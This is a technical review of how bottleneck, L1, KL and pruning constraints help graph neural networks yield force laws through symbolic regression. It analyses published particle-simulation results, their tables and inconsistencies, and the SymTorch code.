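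When forces point equally often in all directions, rotating the axes doesn't change the average L1 penalty, because some forces move closer to an axis while others move away. For forces of unit size, the average is 4/π, or about 1.27, at every orientation. The particle simulations are close to this case, because each coordinate of the starting positions and velocities comes from the same normal distribution. It is therefore not surprising that the L1 network's spring message measured the force along a direction 66 degrees from the x axis.

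The penalty discourages skewed axes. If the node model turns each component into a force of the same size, but along axes 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular, the average penalty rises from 1.27 to 1.47. This gives some support to Cranmer and colleagues' claim that messages of the right width should be rotations of the true force vectors. Their derivation shows only that the messages are a linear transformation of the forces, and a bottleneck alone doesn't favour rotations.

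However, three components can give a lower L1 penalty than two. With three axes 60 degrees apart, the edge model can express each force using only the two axes on either side of it. The average penalty falls to 1.10, about 13 per cent less than with two perpendicular axes. The node model still predicts perfectly, but no component is a linear function of the force over all directions, because each is zero for some directions and follows different linear formulas for others.

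The published results suggest that this didn't happen for the simplest laws. On springs and the 1/r attraction, the two or three most variable components of the L1 networks were almost perfectly linear in the force, with an R² of 1.000. But the calculation shows that a low L1 penalty doesn't guarantee the fewest possible components.

Adding a constant to the messages also raises the penalty if opposite forces are equally common, but the formulas from the L1 networks still contained small constants.

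### The KL penalty

The KL penalty narrows messages by adding noise to them. The idea comes from the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a noisy code and reconstruct the data from it. For each of the 100 message components, the edge model now outputs two numbers, a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ². The network then draws the component at random:

e = μ + σz

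where z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It adds up these noisy messages and passes the sum to the node model as before.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each component, it compares the distribution of e with the standard normal distribution:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

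The penalty is the sum of this quantity over the components, averaged over the messages. Its weight in the loss is 1, compared with 0.01 for the L1 penalty. Cranmer and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both omit the −1 from the formula. The omission adds a constant ½ per component, or 50 for 100 components. This does not affect training, but only the full formula gives zero for a component with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

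Consider a component with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its variance is 0.01, and the logarithm of the variance is −4.61, so

KL = ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 2.3

The penalty is measured in nats, a unit of information, and 2.3 nats is about 3.3 bits. Most of this penalty comes from the low noise. A component that carries no information incurs no KL penalty if it outputs pure noise with a variance of 1, and the node model can learn to ignore it. The KL penalty therefore leaves unneeded components full of noise, whereas an L1 penalty pushes them toward zero. This is why Cranmer and colleagues rank the components of KL networks by their KL divergence instead of their variance.

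The KL penalty also removes cancelling parts. With the same noise, the means (5, −3) add ½(25 + 9) = 17 nats to the penalty, while the means (1, 1) add only 1 nat.

It also penalizes split forces more than unsplit ones, whereas the L1 penalty treats them equally. Suppose the node model needs to receive a force of 2 with a noise variance of 0.01. If one component carries the whole force, the penalty is 3.8 nats, and the other component can output noise without penalty. If each component carries half, both their noises enter the sum, so each can have a variance of only 0.005. Two components then have to be precise instead of one, and the total penalty is 5.3 nats.

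Noise also fixes the scale of the messages. If the edge model made the means ten times smaller and the node model multiplied them by ten, the node model would amplify the noise as well. To keep the same precision, the standard deviation would also have to be ten times smaller, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the penalty on each component. Larger messages increase the penalty through μ². The penalty is lowest when the average of μ² + σ² over the data equals 1, so each informative component settles at about that scale.

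### What the noise does to the linearity argument

The noise in a summed message grows with the number of neighbours, because the network draws it independently for each message and the variances add. If each message's standard deviation is 0.1, the sum's is 0.17 for three neighbours and 0.26 for seven. The node model receives only the sum, so it can't separate the noise from the forces.

Training can reduce the noise, but this increases the KL penalty. A simple calculation shows where the two balance. Suppose that one message component determines one coordinate of the acceleration, and that noise is the only source of error. The average error E is then proportional to σ, and the part of the loss that depends on σ is

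E + ½σ² − ln σ

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero and multiplying by σ gives

E = 1 − σ²

If σ is small, the noise therefore adds an error of just under 1 unit of acceleration for each coordinate, no matter how strong the forces are. For two-dimensional springs, this predicts a total error of just under 2. The KL network of Cranmer and colleagues had an error of 1.7, compared with 0.045 for the L1 network. The calculation is less accurate in three dimensions, where it predicts just under 3 but the error was 3.8.

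The argument that messages must be linear in the force assumes perfect prediction, so errors of this size undermine it. Noise also reduces how much a small distortion adds to the training error. Without noise, an error of 0.1 in a predicted acceleration raises the training error by 0.1. If noise already causes an average error of 1, the same distortion raises the average by only about 0.003, because it makes some predictions worse and others better. Training then does little to correct a slightly nonlinear relationship between message and force.

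This may have contributed to the failed spring extraction described earlier, which lacked the factor 1 − 1/r. The missing part of the force, −2(Δx, Δy, Δz)/r, has length 2, so in three dimensions it contributes about 1 to each coordinate on average, which is about the size of the noise.

The noise also seems to distort the trained functions themselves. Tan and colleagues remove the sampling noise at evaluation by using the mean messages instead of random draws, but their KL network still had an error of 7.29 on springs, against 0.20 for their L1 network.

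### Does noise align the messages with the axes?

Tan and colleagues recovered the right form of the law from KL networks for springs and 1/r² attraction. In both cases, one message component contained only Δx and the other only Δy. The linearity argument doesn't require this separation.

Research on variational autoencoders partly explains this. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius showed in 2019 that independent noise in each component encourages the components to affect the output in perpendicular directions. In simple cases, these are the principal directions, along which the data vary most.

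The same effect applies to messages. Suppose two components have equal noise and the node model turns each into a force along its own axis. If the axes are 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular, the squares of the means have to be a third larger on average to produce the same forces, and the noise is no lower. Perpendicular axes therefore have a lower KL penalty, which can explain why the learned axes are perpendicular. But if forces vary equally in all directions, there are no principal directions, and every pair of perpendicular axes has the same penalty, so the noise can't explain why the axes coincide with x and y.

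The alignment doesn't depend on noise either. A bottleneck network that Tan and colleagues trained on charged particles also had Δx in one component and Δy in the other. One possible cause is the prediction error, which adds up the absolute errors along x and y. A mistake of size 1 in the force along one message axis adds 1 to this total if the axis coincides with x or y, but 1.41 if the axis lies halfway between them, because the mistake then affects both coordinates. Large mistakes that affect one component at a time, perhaps in close encounters, would favour alignment. The effect can't be very strong, because other networks trained on the same kind of error, such as the bottleneck network for springs, produced mixtures.

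### Pruning

Pruning removes message components directly instead of penalizing them. At each pruning step, Tan and colleagues run the edge model on 10,240 random points from the validation set, which is not used for training. They measure how much each component varies over these points and set the least variable ones to zero. The number of remaining components falls along a cosine curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Pruning finishes 65 per cent of the way through training, and the network trains at its final width for the rest.

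On this schedule, a message pruned from 100 components to two would have 85 left after about a sixth of the training, 51 after a third and 16 after half. Once the message has only as many components as the force, it cannot contain a null-space component, so the linearity argument applies as it does for a bottleneck. Unlike the penalties, pruning adds nothing to the loss that could distort the remaining components.

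In SymTorch, the software from Tan and colleagues, pruning automatically chooses which message components to keep, but the user must choose how many. In the source code, the function that sets up pruning takes this final width as an argument called target_dim, which has no default value. Pruning continues to that width without checking whether the prediction error has started to rise, so it can't stop early or continue further. Tan and colleagues describe pruning as similar to a bottleneck, with the advantage that researchers don't need to know the system's dimensionality beforehand. They also credit it with "automatically discovering the optimal dimension", which the code doesn't support.

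SymTorch's notebook for the particle experiments, *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, is consistent with this. It uses an earlier version of the software, and its pruned and bottleneck networks each have two message elements, the same as the number of dimensions in the simulation.

A worked example in the documentation, SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, shows what happens when the supplied number is too large. The task is to predict a single number,

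y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄

from five inputs, with a little noise added to the training data. The first part of the network has 32 outputs, and a final linear layer combines them into the prediction. The demo sets target_dim to 2, and pruning leaves outputs 0 and 21. Symbolic regression gives

e₀ = −9.18x₀² + (x₀ + 3.79) sin x₄

e₂₁ = 9.05x₀² + 0.23x₀x₄ − 4.99 sin x₄

Neither output is x₀² or sin x₄ alone. The final layer computes −0.104e₀ + 0.178e₂₁ − 0.003, which equals 2.57x₀² − 1.28 sin x₄ plus small leftover terms. The prediction is close to the true formula, but the two outputs have a one-dimensional null space, so if e₀ rises by 0.178 and e₂₁ by 0.104, the changes cancel.

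One output would have been enough, because the final layer is linear and the target is a single number. The demo's results confirm this, since one of the formulas that symbolic regression found for the final layer, 0.276e₂₁ + 0.034, uses only one of the two outputs and accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variation. Pruning kept the second output because the user had asked for two. That matches the number of terms in the true formula, which a researcher studying an unknown law wouldn't know.

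Ranking components by how much they vary can also fail, because a component can vary a lot without affecting the output. Suppose one component is 0.1f, where f is the force, and the node model multiplies it by 10. Two other components are n and −n, which cancel. If n varies more than 0.1f, pruning to a single component removes the only one that contains the force.

Training can repair this kind of mistake. Once its partner is gone, n no longer cancels, so it causes prediction errors, and training can turn the surviving component into one that carries the force. Pruned components can also come back, because SymTorch ranks all the components again at every pruning step, using their unmasked values. A component that it had set to zero can then replace one that now varies less.

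The L1 and KL penalties come closer to finding the number of components, because the user sets only the strength of the penalty and can then count how many components still carry information. The cosmology network ended up with a single component this way, although nobody knew the right number in advance. In the particle tests, however, Cranmer and colleagues examined as many components as the simulation had dimensions, and Tan and colleagues examined the top two. With pruning, researchers could look for the number by retraining with different target numbers of components and finding the smallest that doesn't increase the prediction error.

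## How often did each constraint recover the true law in controlled tests?

Researchers have compared these constraints on simulated particles, whose true force laws are known. The main experiments date from 2020 and 2026, after a smaller one in 2019. Networks with a bottleneck recovered the correct form of the law in every test reported, while the penalties worked less reliably. But each result seems to come from a single trained network, and the published accounts contain several contradictions.

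### The 2019 workshop paper

In *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), Cranmer, Xu and colleagues tested only bottleneck networks. They set up 100,000 simulations with random masses and starting conditions. In three systems, six particles attracted each other with a force that varied as 1/r in two dimensions, 1/r² in two dimensions, or 1/r² in three. In the fourth, a string of ten nodes hung under gravity with its ends fixed, and the force between nodes grew as r².

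In all four systems, the messages were close to linear combinations of the true force components. The researchers ran symbolic regression on only one of them, the 1/r attraction, and obtained

(0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r²

This has the right form. The abstract describes the result as Newton's law of gravitation, but Newton's law is an inverse-square law. Gravity would follow a 1/r law in a two-dimensional world.

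They also trained networks of different message widths on four or six particles and tested them on other numbers of particles. As particles were added, the error rose sharply for networks with more than three message components, but much less for those with two or three. They suggest that the wide networks had split the calculation of the force between the edge model and the node model in a way that worked only for the number of particles in training.

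### The 2020 experiment

The next year, Cranmer and colleagues compared the bottleneck with the L1 penalty, the KL penalty and the standard network. They simulated six force laws in two and three dimensions, with four and eight particles, and ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps. The laws were the two attractions, springs, damped springs, a force that switches off at short distances, and a force of q₁q₂/r² between charged particles, where each charge is 1 or −1.

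For a simulation with D dimensions, they took the D message components with the highest variance (or the highest KL divergence, for KL networks), fit each one as a linear combination of the true force components, and calculated the R². They also ran symbolic regression on the most significant component and recorded whether it recovered the force law. The table gives both results for each network.

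| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
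| Springs, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |
| Laws recovered | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Outside the KL column, the two tests agree completely, since the regression succeeded whenever R² was above 0.9 and failed whenever it was below 0.05. They disagree in the KL column, where the regression recovered the law for three-dimensional springs, where R² was 0.214, but not for the 1/r² attraction in two dimensions, where R² was 0.770. One possible reason is that R² covers two or three components while the regression needs only one good component. Noise could also have lowered R² without changing the underlying formula, if the researchers calculated R² from the noisy messages.

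The standard network's messages may still contain the force despite their low R², which was calculated using only the most variable components. The node model may recover the force by combining all 100 components.

The L1 networks' R² on charges is even lower than the standard network's, possibly because the edge model leaves out the receiver's charge q₁ and the node model multiplies by it instead. A message proportional to q₂Δx/r³ then matches the force for receivers with a charge of 1 and is the exact opposite for receivers with a charge of −1. Over all receivers the two groups cancel and R² is zero, although the message is perfectly linear in the force for each receiver. This can't fully explain the result, because symbolic regression could still have found q₂Δx/r³, but it failed too. Either the messages had some other fault, or the researchers counted a formula without q₁ as a failure.

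### Accurate networks and readable networks

Cranmer and colleagues measured prediction errors on new simulations for all twelve systems, including the four that they left out of the recovery test.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Charges, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
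| 1/r², 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |
| Damped springs, 2D | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Damped springs, 3D | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Discontinuous, 2D | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| Discontinuous, 3D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.2 |

The L1 network had the lowest error on eight of the twelve systems and tied for the lowest on another, but accuracy was a poor guide to whether the law could be recovered. On charges in three dimensions, the L1 network was the most accurate of the four, yet its R² was 0.002 and the regression failed. Always distilling the bottleneck network would have recovered the law for all eight systems tested for recovery, compared with six for distilling only the most accurate network on each system.

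A network with large errors could still yield the true law. The KL network's error on two-dimensional springs was about 38 times the L1 network's, but symbolic regression still found the spring law. This is possible because the regression describes only the edge model. Noise added to the messages, or a badly trained node model, can ruin the predictions while leaving the edge model's formula intact.

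The paper does not explain why damped springs and discontinuous forces were left out of the recovery test. For damped springs, the right answer is not obvious. The damping depends only on the receiver's own velocity, so the network predicts equally well whether the node model calculates the damping without any message or the edge model adds a share of it to every message.

### Contradictions in the 2020 results

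In Cranmer and colleagues' tests on eight systems, the bottleneck network's messages had a higher R² with the true forces than the L1 network's on four systems and an equal R² on three. The L1 network led only on three-dimensional springs, by 1.000 to 0.995. The average R² was 0.989 for the bottleneck and 0.747 for L1. Most of that gap comes from charges, but even without them the L1 average is not higher. These results contradict the paper's statement that the L1 networks' messages had the highest correlations with the true forces.

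The researchers count the KL network for three-dimensional springs as a failure in one place and a success in another. Their examples of failed reconstructions include the formula discussed earlier, 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which leaves out the spring's rest length, but their table marks the same system as a success. They produced the printed formulas with Eureqa, a commercial program, and switched to PySR for the table because Eureqa didn't let them fix the search settings. They report that, given enough time, the two programs gave equivalent results for formulas this simple, so the most likely explanation is that one search ran longer or was luckier. The formulas could also come from different networks. If the printed formula is the right one to count, the KL total falls from four to three.

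The paper gives two descriptions of the discontinuous force that don't match. In the main text, the force is zero at distances below 2 and has strength r² beyond that. In the appendix, the potential energy beyond 2 is (r − 1)², which gives a force of 2(r − 1). Doubling the distance from 3 to 6 multiplies the first force by 4 and the second by 2.5. The formula extracted from the L1 network contains rΔx and rΔy, which agrees with the main text. If the simulation used the potential in the appendix, the extracted formula is wrong and this example is not a successful reconstruction.

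One of the successes is also incomplete. For the 1/r² attraction in three dimensions, a bottleneck network gave

(0.021m₂Δx − 0.077m₂Δy)/r³

The formula has no Δz term. It is still a valid linear combination of the force components if the message measures the force along a direction perpendicular to the z axis. Alternatively, the message may have contained a small Δz term that the search dropped to make the formula simpler.

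For the 1/r attraction, the formula chosen from the 2020 list is (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², whose coefficients are almost exactly ten times those of the 2019 formula. Each message component measures an arbitrary direction, so two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to agree this closely on it. The 2020 list probably describes the 2019 network, with its messages in different units.

If so, the formula without the receiver's mass and the bottleneck's R² of 1.000 for the same law come from different networks, which is one of the two explanations suggested earlier for that mismatch. The other explanation, that the "true force" had already been divided by m₁, also has some support, because Cranmer and colleagues wrote that force as m₂/r in 2019. Their search could not have found a formula containing m₁, because m₁ was not among its variables. But m₁ varies widely between particles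 and the formula still fits very closely, so the message can hardly have depended on m₁.

### The 2026 replication

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment using the 2020 simulation code, with four particles in two dimensions. They tested springs, charges and the two attractions, and added pruning to the four earlier training strategies. Their edge and node models had three hidden layers instead of two, and each network trained for about 1.1 million steps. As in 2020, they shifted all the particles together by a random amount during training. This leaves every displacement unchanged, which encourages the network to ignore absolute positions and makes the messages easier to write in terms of Δx and Δy.

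They ran symbolic regression on two message components per network, whereas the 2020 tests used one. The search took about ten minutes per edge model on an Apple M4 Max processor. In the table below, "one axis" means that only Δx or only Δy appears, and "separate axes" means that one message contains Δx and the other Δy.

| Law | Message | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
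| Charges | 1 | no | yes, separate axes | no | no | yes |
| Charges | 2 | no | yes, separate axes | yes, one axis | no | yes, one axis |
| 1/r | 1 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1/r | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, extra constant |
| 1/r² | 1 | yes, one axis | yes | yes, one axis | yes, separate axes | yes |
| 1/r² | 2 | no | yes | no | yes, separate axes | yes |
| Springs | 1 | yes, Δy only | yes | yes | yes, separate axes | yes |
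| Springs | 2 | yes, Δy only | yes | yes, one axis | yes, separate axes | yes |
| Correct form | | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The totals for the bottleneck, L1 and KL networks are the same as in 2020, but partly by coincidence. The earlier totals count eight systems with one component each, while these count four systems with two components each.

The prediction errors were again only weakly related to whether each constraint recovered the true law. The last column gives the standard deviation of the accelerations, calculated from the variance that Tan and colleagues report.

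| Law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.20 | 19.12 | 18.06 | 39.80 | 19.40 | 237.5 |
| 1/r | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 15.40 | 0.28 | 9.4 |
| 1/r² | 24.07 | 25.25 | 21.67 | 57.80 | 23.77 | 314.1 |
| Springs | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 7.29 | 0.23 | 7.5 |

The L1 network was the most accurate on charges and on the 1/r² attraction, the only two laws for which just one of its two messages had the right form. The KL network had similar errors on these laws (17 and 18 per cent of the standard deviation), yet it recovered neither message for charges and both for the 1/r² attraction. On springs, its error was nearly as large as the standard deviation, but both messages were correct.

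### Partial successes

Some notes in the recovery table matter more than others. Separate axes are harmless, because a message along x and another along y together determine the whole force. A single message with one displacement is also a valid linear combination of the force components, but it becomes a problem when the other message fails, as with the L1 network on charges, because the two messages then give the force in only one direction.

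The standard network's spring result has the same weakness. Both message components had the correct form but contained only Δy, so they both describe the vertical force and omit the horizontal one. The network predicted horizontal accelerations well, so it must have sent the horizontal force through some of its other 98 components.

A stricter test would check whether the two messages together give the whole force. The standard network would then fail on all four laws, while the bottleneck and pruned networks would succeed on all four. The KL network would succeed on two, and so would the L1 network, provided that its two messages for the 1/r attraction point in different directions. The standard network's 2026 results would then look much more like those of 2020, when it recovered nothing.

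Extra constants are harder to judge. From the pruned network trained on charges, Tan and colleagues extracted

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086

The constant at the end is a harmless offset. The one next to r has a counterpart in the simulated law, because r in the formula includes the 0.01 that the simulation adds to each distance. Written in terms of r, the simulated force is proportional to q₁q₂Δx/((r − 0.01)r²). The extracted constant has the wrong sign and is more than three times too large, which hardly matters when r is 1 but makes the force about a third too small when r is 0.1. The 0.033 next to Δx has no counterpart in the simulation.

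Whether such a formula counts as exact depends on how large a constant one accepts as fitting error. The L1 formula for the 1/r² attraction is a clearer failure because it has a constant of 0.435 next to the displacements. If that formula is not counted as a success, the L1 total is five of eight.

Some details of the 2026 account also conflict. Tan and colleagues list a gravitational force in the text where their tables have charges. They keep every fifth step of 10,000 simulations of 1,000 steps each, which should give two million samples, but they report one million. They also report training for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), while SymTorch's notebook gives 200 for the reported results. Both mention 1.1 million training steps, which fits 100 epochs of 700,000 samples in batches of 64.

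The notebook also contains a bug that would affect KL networks. The code should choose which outputs to distill using the positions of the two most informative components, but it uses the values of the messages instead. The notebook's demonstration uses a bottleneck network, so the faulty lines never run there. The published KL formulas are too sensible to have come from this code, so the researchers probably used a different version.

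### One network for each result

Tan and colleagues report one result for each combination of law and training strategy, without repeated runs or error bars. SymTorch's notebook uses a single random seed, 290402, to split the data and to choose the 5,000 examples for symbolic regression. The 2020 tables also contain one value per network. Different starting weights or another run of the search could change some outcomes.

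Even so, the difference between the bottleneck and the standard network in 2020 is unlikely to be luck. If the two were equally likely to succeed and the eight systems were independent, the bottleneck would get all eight successes only about once in 13,000 times. The difference between L1's six successes and KL's four is much weaker evidence, because two equally good methods with ten successes between them would differ by at least two about six times in ten.

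Both experiments tested the same four laws in two dimensions, which gives a rough check on repeatability. The fairest comparison uses only the first message from 2026, because the notebook treats it as the more important one and the 2020 tests used only the most significant component. The bottleneck recovered all four laws both times, and the L1 network recovered all but charges both times. The KL network recovered springs in both experiments, but it recovered the 1/r attraction only in 2020 and the 1/r² attraction only in 2026. The standard network recovered none of the four laws in 2020, but recovered springs and the 1/r² attraction in 2026.

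Several changes could have helped the standard network in 2026, including the deeper models and possibly longer training. A stronger penalty on the network's weights was not among them, because Tan and colleagues kept the 2020 coefficient but divided the penalty by the number of weights, which makes it weaker. Chance could also have helped, since symbolic regression can find the law in any component that happens to contain very little null-space material.

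The search itself can also fail on a good network. In a shortened demonstration in SymTorch's notebook, a bottleneck network learns the spring law, and symbolic regression runs for 200 iterations instead of the 7,000 used for the published results. About 15 per cent of the way through, one of the leading formulas was

log(r)(Δx + 0.71Δy)

The true factor is 1 − 1/r. The logarithm also changes sign at the spring's rest length of 1 and has the same slope there. It reduces the error by almost 80 per cent compared with a constant. But at a distance of 5 the logarithm is 1.61 and the true factor is 0.8, so the formula makes the force about twice as strong as it should be. Stopping the search at this formula would have counted as a failure, even if the network's messages were perfectly linear in the force.

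## Why does a network built from separate parts make the formula findable?

Symbolic regression can fail even when it only has to find one function of a few variables. Its chances are much worse when it has to find two functions at once and the data contain only their combined result. Cranmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented problem. Each example has 100 time steps, five measurements per step, and a single number z that depends on all of them:

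y_j = exp(x_j,3) + cos(2x_j,1)

z = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀₀)²

Here x_j,3 is the third measurement at step j. The data include the measurements and z, but not the intermediate values y_j.

A program that searched for z directly would have 500 input variables to choose from. The formula would also contain 100 copies of a seven-node expression and 99 additions. Tan and colleagues capped formula complexity at 25 in their particle tests.

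### One joint search or two separate ones

If researchers already know that z has the form f(Σ_j g(x_j)), the program only has to find f and g, which are both short. Cranmer and colleagues assume a billion candidates for each. If the program can only compare its results with z, it can't score a candidate for g without also choosing an f, so it must search 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs. If it could score the two functions separately, it would have to search only 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million candidates per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches about 33 minutes.

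The numbers of candidate formulas multiply in a joint search because it has to find a longer string of symbols. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* that M symbols can form M^L strings of length L. Ten symbols give a billion strings of length nine, and doubling the length squares that number.

Separate searches need values for y_j, which a neural network can supply. One part computes a number for each time step, the network adds these numbers, and another part turns the sum into z. Training adjusts both parts together by following the gradient of the error. Lemos and colleagues fit a network first because a search over discrete symbols has no gradient to follow. After training, g and f can be searched for separately, with five inputs for g and one for f.

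The main assumption in this arithmetic is that the trained parts match f and g. They needn't match exactly, because the earlier argument about summed messages allows a change of scale and an added constant. If the first part computes 3g + 1, the second can compute ((s − 100)/3)² from the sum s, and that formula is still short. But if the first part computes something with no short formula, a separate search for it will fail however few candidates there are. The standard particle network has the same two parts as the bottleneck network, but it yielded none of the eight laws in 2020.

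The form f(Σ_j g(x_j)) also has to fit the rule being sought. The sum is the same whatever the order of the time steps, so no f and g could describe a rule that depends on the change from one step to the next.

Finally, the arithmetic treats the search as a list that the program works through from top to bottom. A genetic search instead improves candidates that already work fairly well, so a joint search is less hopeless than 10¹⁸ suggests. Qiu, Liu and Yao (2024), in *Neural Symbolic Regression of Complex Network Dynamics*, provide a measurement. They studied systems of connected nodes, such as regions in an epidemic, in which the state x_i of each node changes at the rate

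F(x_i) + Σ_j G(x_i, x_j)

Their program keeps one population of candidates for F and another for G, and scores combinations of the two by simulating the whole system. When it evolved both populations at every step, it found the right forms in 31 per cent of cases for an epidemic model and 47 per cent for a model of interacting species. When it instead used the two parts of a trained network as references, and evolved whichever population was further from its reference, it succeeded every time on both models.

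### Symbolic regression on the raw particle data

Cranmer and colleagues also ran symbolic regression without a network. They gave Eureqa the features of every particle in a six-particle system with a 1/r² force, and asked for the acceleration of particle 2 along the x axis. After the search had converged, one of its equations was

a₂ = 0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 288,000x₁/(2080y₄ + 446y₄²) − 0.0000598x₆ − 109x₁

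The equation leaves out the position of particle 2, so it gives the same acceleration wherever that particle is. It contains no masses or distances, and particles 3 and 5 don't appear at all. It gives an infinite acceleration whenever particle 4 crosses the x axis away from x₁ = 0, because the second denominator is then zero. The researchers call the equation meaningless and report that all the solutions fitted very poorly, but don't give the errors.

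The true formula is a sum of five terms, one for each of the other particles. In two dimensions, writing it in raw coordinates takes about 100 nodes, while writing a single force component in terms of mass, displacement and distance takes seven.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the direct search, which apparently received only raw coordinates, while the searches on the edge model received displacements and distances. With those inputs, the five-term formula would shrink to about 40 nodes. That is still long, but giving the direct search the same inputs would have shown more clearly how much of the improvement came from the network. Tan and colleagues also write that symbolic regression fails on the raw data, but they support this with the search-space argument and report no result.

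### How work leaks between parts

Separate parts help only if each one learns the function it was meant to represent. Training scores only the combined prediction, so it allows any change in one part that the others cancel out.

The model of interacting species shows how this can happen. Its node function is F = x_i(α − θx_i), where α and θ are constants, and its edge function is G = −x_i x_j. Suppose that every species interacts with exactly four others. If we add x_i to each edge term and subtract 4x_i from the node function, the rate of change stays the same:

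F = x_i(α − 4 − θx_i), G = x_i(1 − x_j)

Both formulas are short and fit the data perfectly, but G now has the wrong form. The mistake shows up only if the number of neighbours changes. With six neighbours, the edge terms add 6x_i while the node function still subtracts 4x_i.

Qiu and colleagues used random graphs in which the number of neighbours varies, which rules out this exact exchange. They still found pairs of formulas that together fitted the observed data but were individually far from the true functions, and these pairs predicted poorly beyond the observed period.

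A scaling factor can also shift from one part of the network to another. In *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024), a network learned both an interaction function and the strength of each connection. Doubling every strength and halving the function leaves the predictions unchanged, so the learned strengths had an arbitrary scale. Symbolic regression on the interaction function also recovered the scaling factor needed to correct the strengths.

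An encoder, a part that converts raw measurements into new variables, can cause a different kind of leak. Suppose the true law is that x changes at the rate 1 − x. If a flexible encoder passes on u = x³ instead of x, the next part has to compute the rate of change of u, which is 3u^(2/3) − 3u. The decoder can undo the cube, so the predictions are no less accurate, but the next part now has to learn a formula with a fractional power instead of a linear one.

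Splitting one function across several message components is also a kind of leak. A spring's force is zero at its rest length, so one message component could carry the force when the spring is compressed and another when it is stretched. The node model would only have to add them. Each component would then need an if-then formula, and neither would contain the whole law.

### Keeping each part to its own job

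The simplest protection is to restrict what each part receives. In the particle networks, the edge model can't compute anything that depends on a third particle, and the node model can't compute the individual forces itself when the messages are narrow. These restrictions help only when the true interactions are between pairs.

Researchers can also make one part too simple to do another's work. Lemos and colleagues trained a graph network on the motion of the Sun, planets and moons, but replaced the node model with a division of the total force on each body by one learned number. A single number per body can't represent any of the force's dependence on distance. Doubling all the forces and all the learned numbers would still give the same accelerations, so they fixed the scale by setting the Sun's number to 1.

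Tan and colleagues applied a similar approach to the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Their encoder is a single linear layer with an added constant, and their decoder is the encoder's pseudoinverse, which has no adjustable weights of its own. The encoder can stretch, rotate or mix the variables, but it can't cube them, so the network between the encoder and decoder has to represent the nonlinear part of the law.

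A penalty can discourage a network from moving a particular term between its parts while leaving the parts flexible. *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026) describes a network that learns how simulated neurons affect each other. Its training loss can include a penalty on the node function's value at zero activity, which discourages the network from moving a constant between the node function and the summed input. Another penalty discourages the node function from increasing with the neuron's own activity. Each penalty builds in an assumption that may not hold for other systems. In the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, for example, the node function is a constant frequency ω, so penalizing its value at zero would push the network away from the true law.

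Researchers can also look for separate parts after training. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) uses a trained network's derivatives to detect whether the target splits into a sum or product of simpler functions. For a function of the form g(x) + h(y), the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere, because changing y doesn't affect the slope in x. This test wouldn't work on the piecewise linear ReLU networks used for the particles, because within each piece their second derivatives are zero whether or not the function separates. The NestyNet method uses a network with smoother, exactly computable derivatives.

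### Errors when the formulas go back in

Even when the parts match the true functions, two errors separate a formula from the data. The network only approximates the true function, and the formula only approximates the network. In the worst case the errors add up:

|formula − truth| ≤ |formula − network| + |network − truth|

Summing can enlarge errors in the formula for g. In the example with 100 time steps, if the formula is always 0.01 too high, the sum is too high by 1. A true sum of 200 becomes 201, and z becomes 40,401 instead of 40,000. If the errors were independent and as often positive as negative, they would mostly cancel, with a typical total of about 0.1. The formula for f can't correct the consistent error because the search fitted f to sums from the network, not to sums from the formula for g.

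Qiu and colleagues avoided fitting formulas directly to the network's parts because they considered the parts too inaccurate. When they applied the 2020 method to their own test systems, it found the right forms in 15 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Those tests were harder than the particle tests in one respect, because the method had to use rates of change estimated from the observations, whereas the particle simulations supplied the accelerations.

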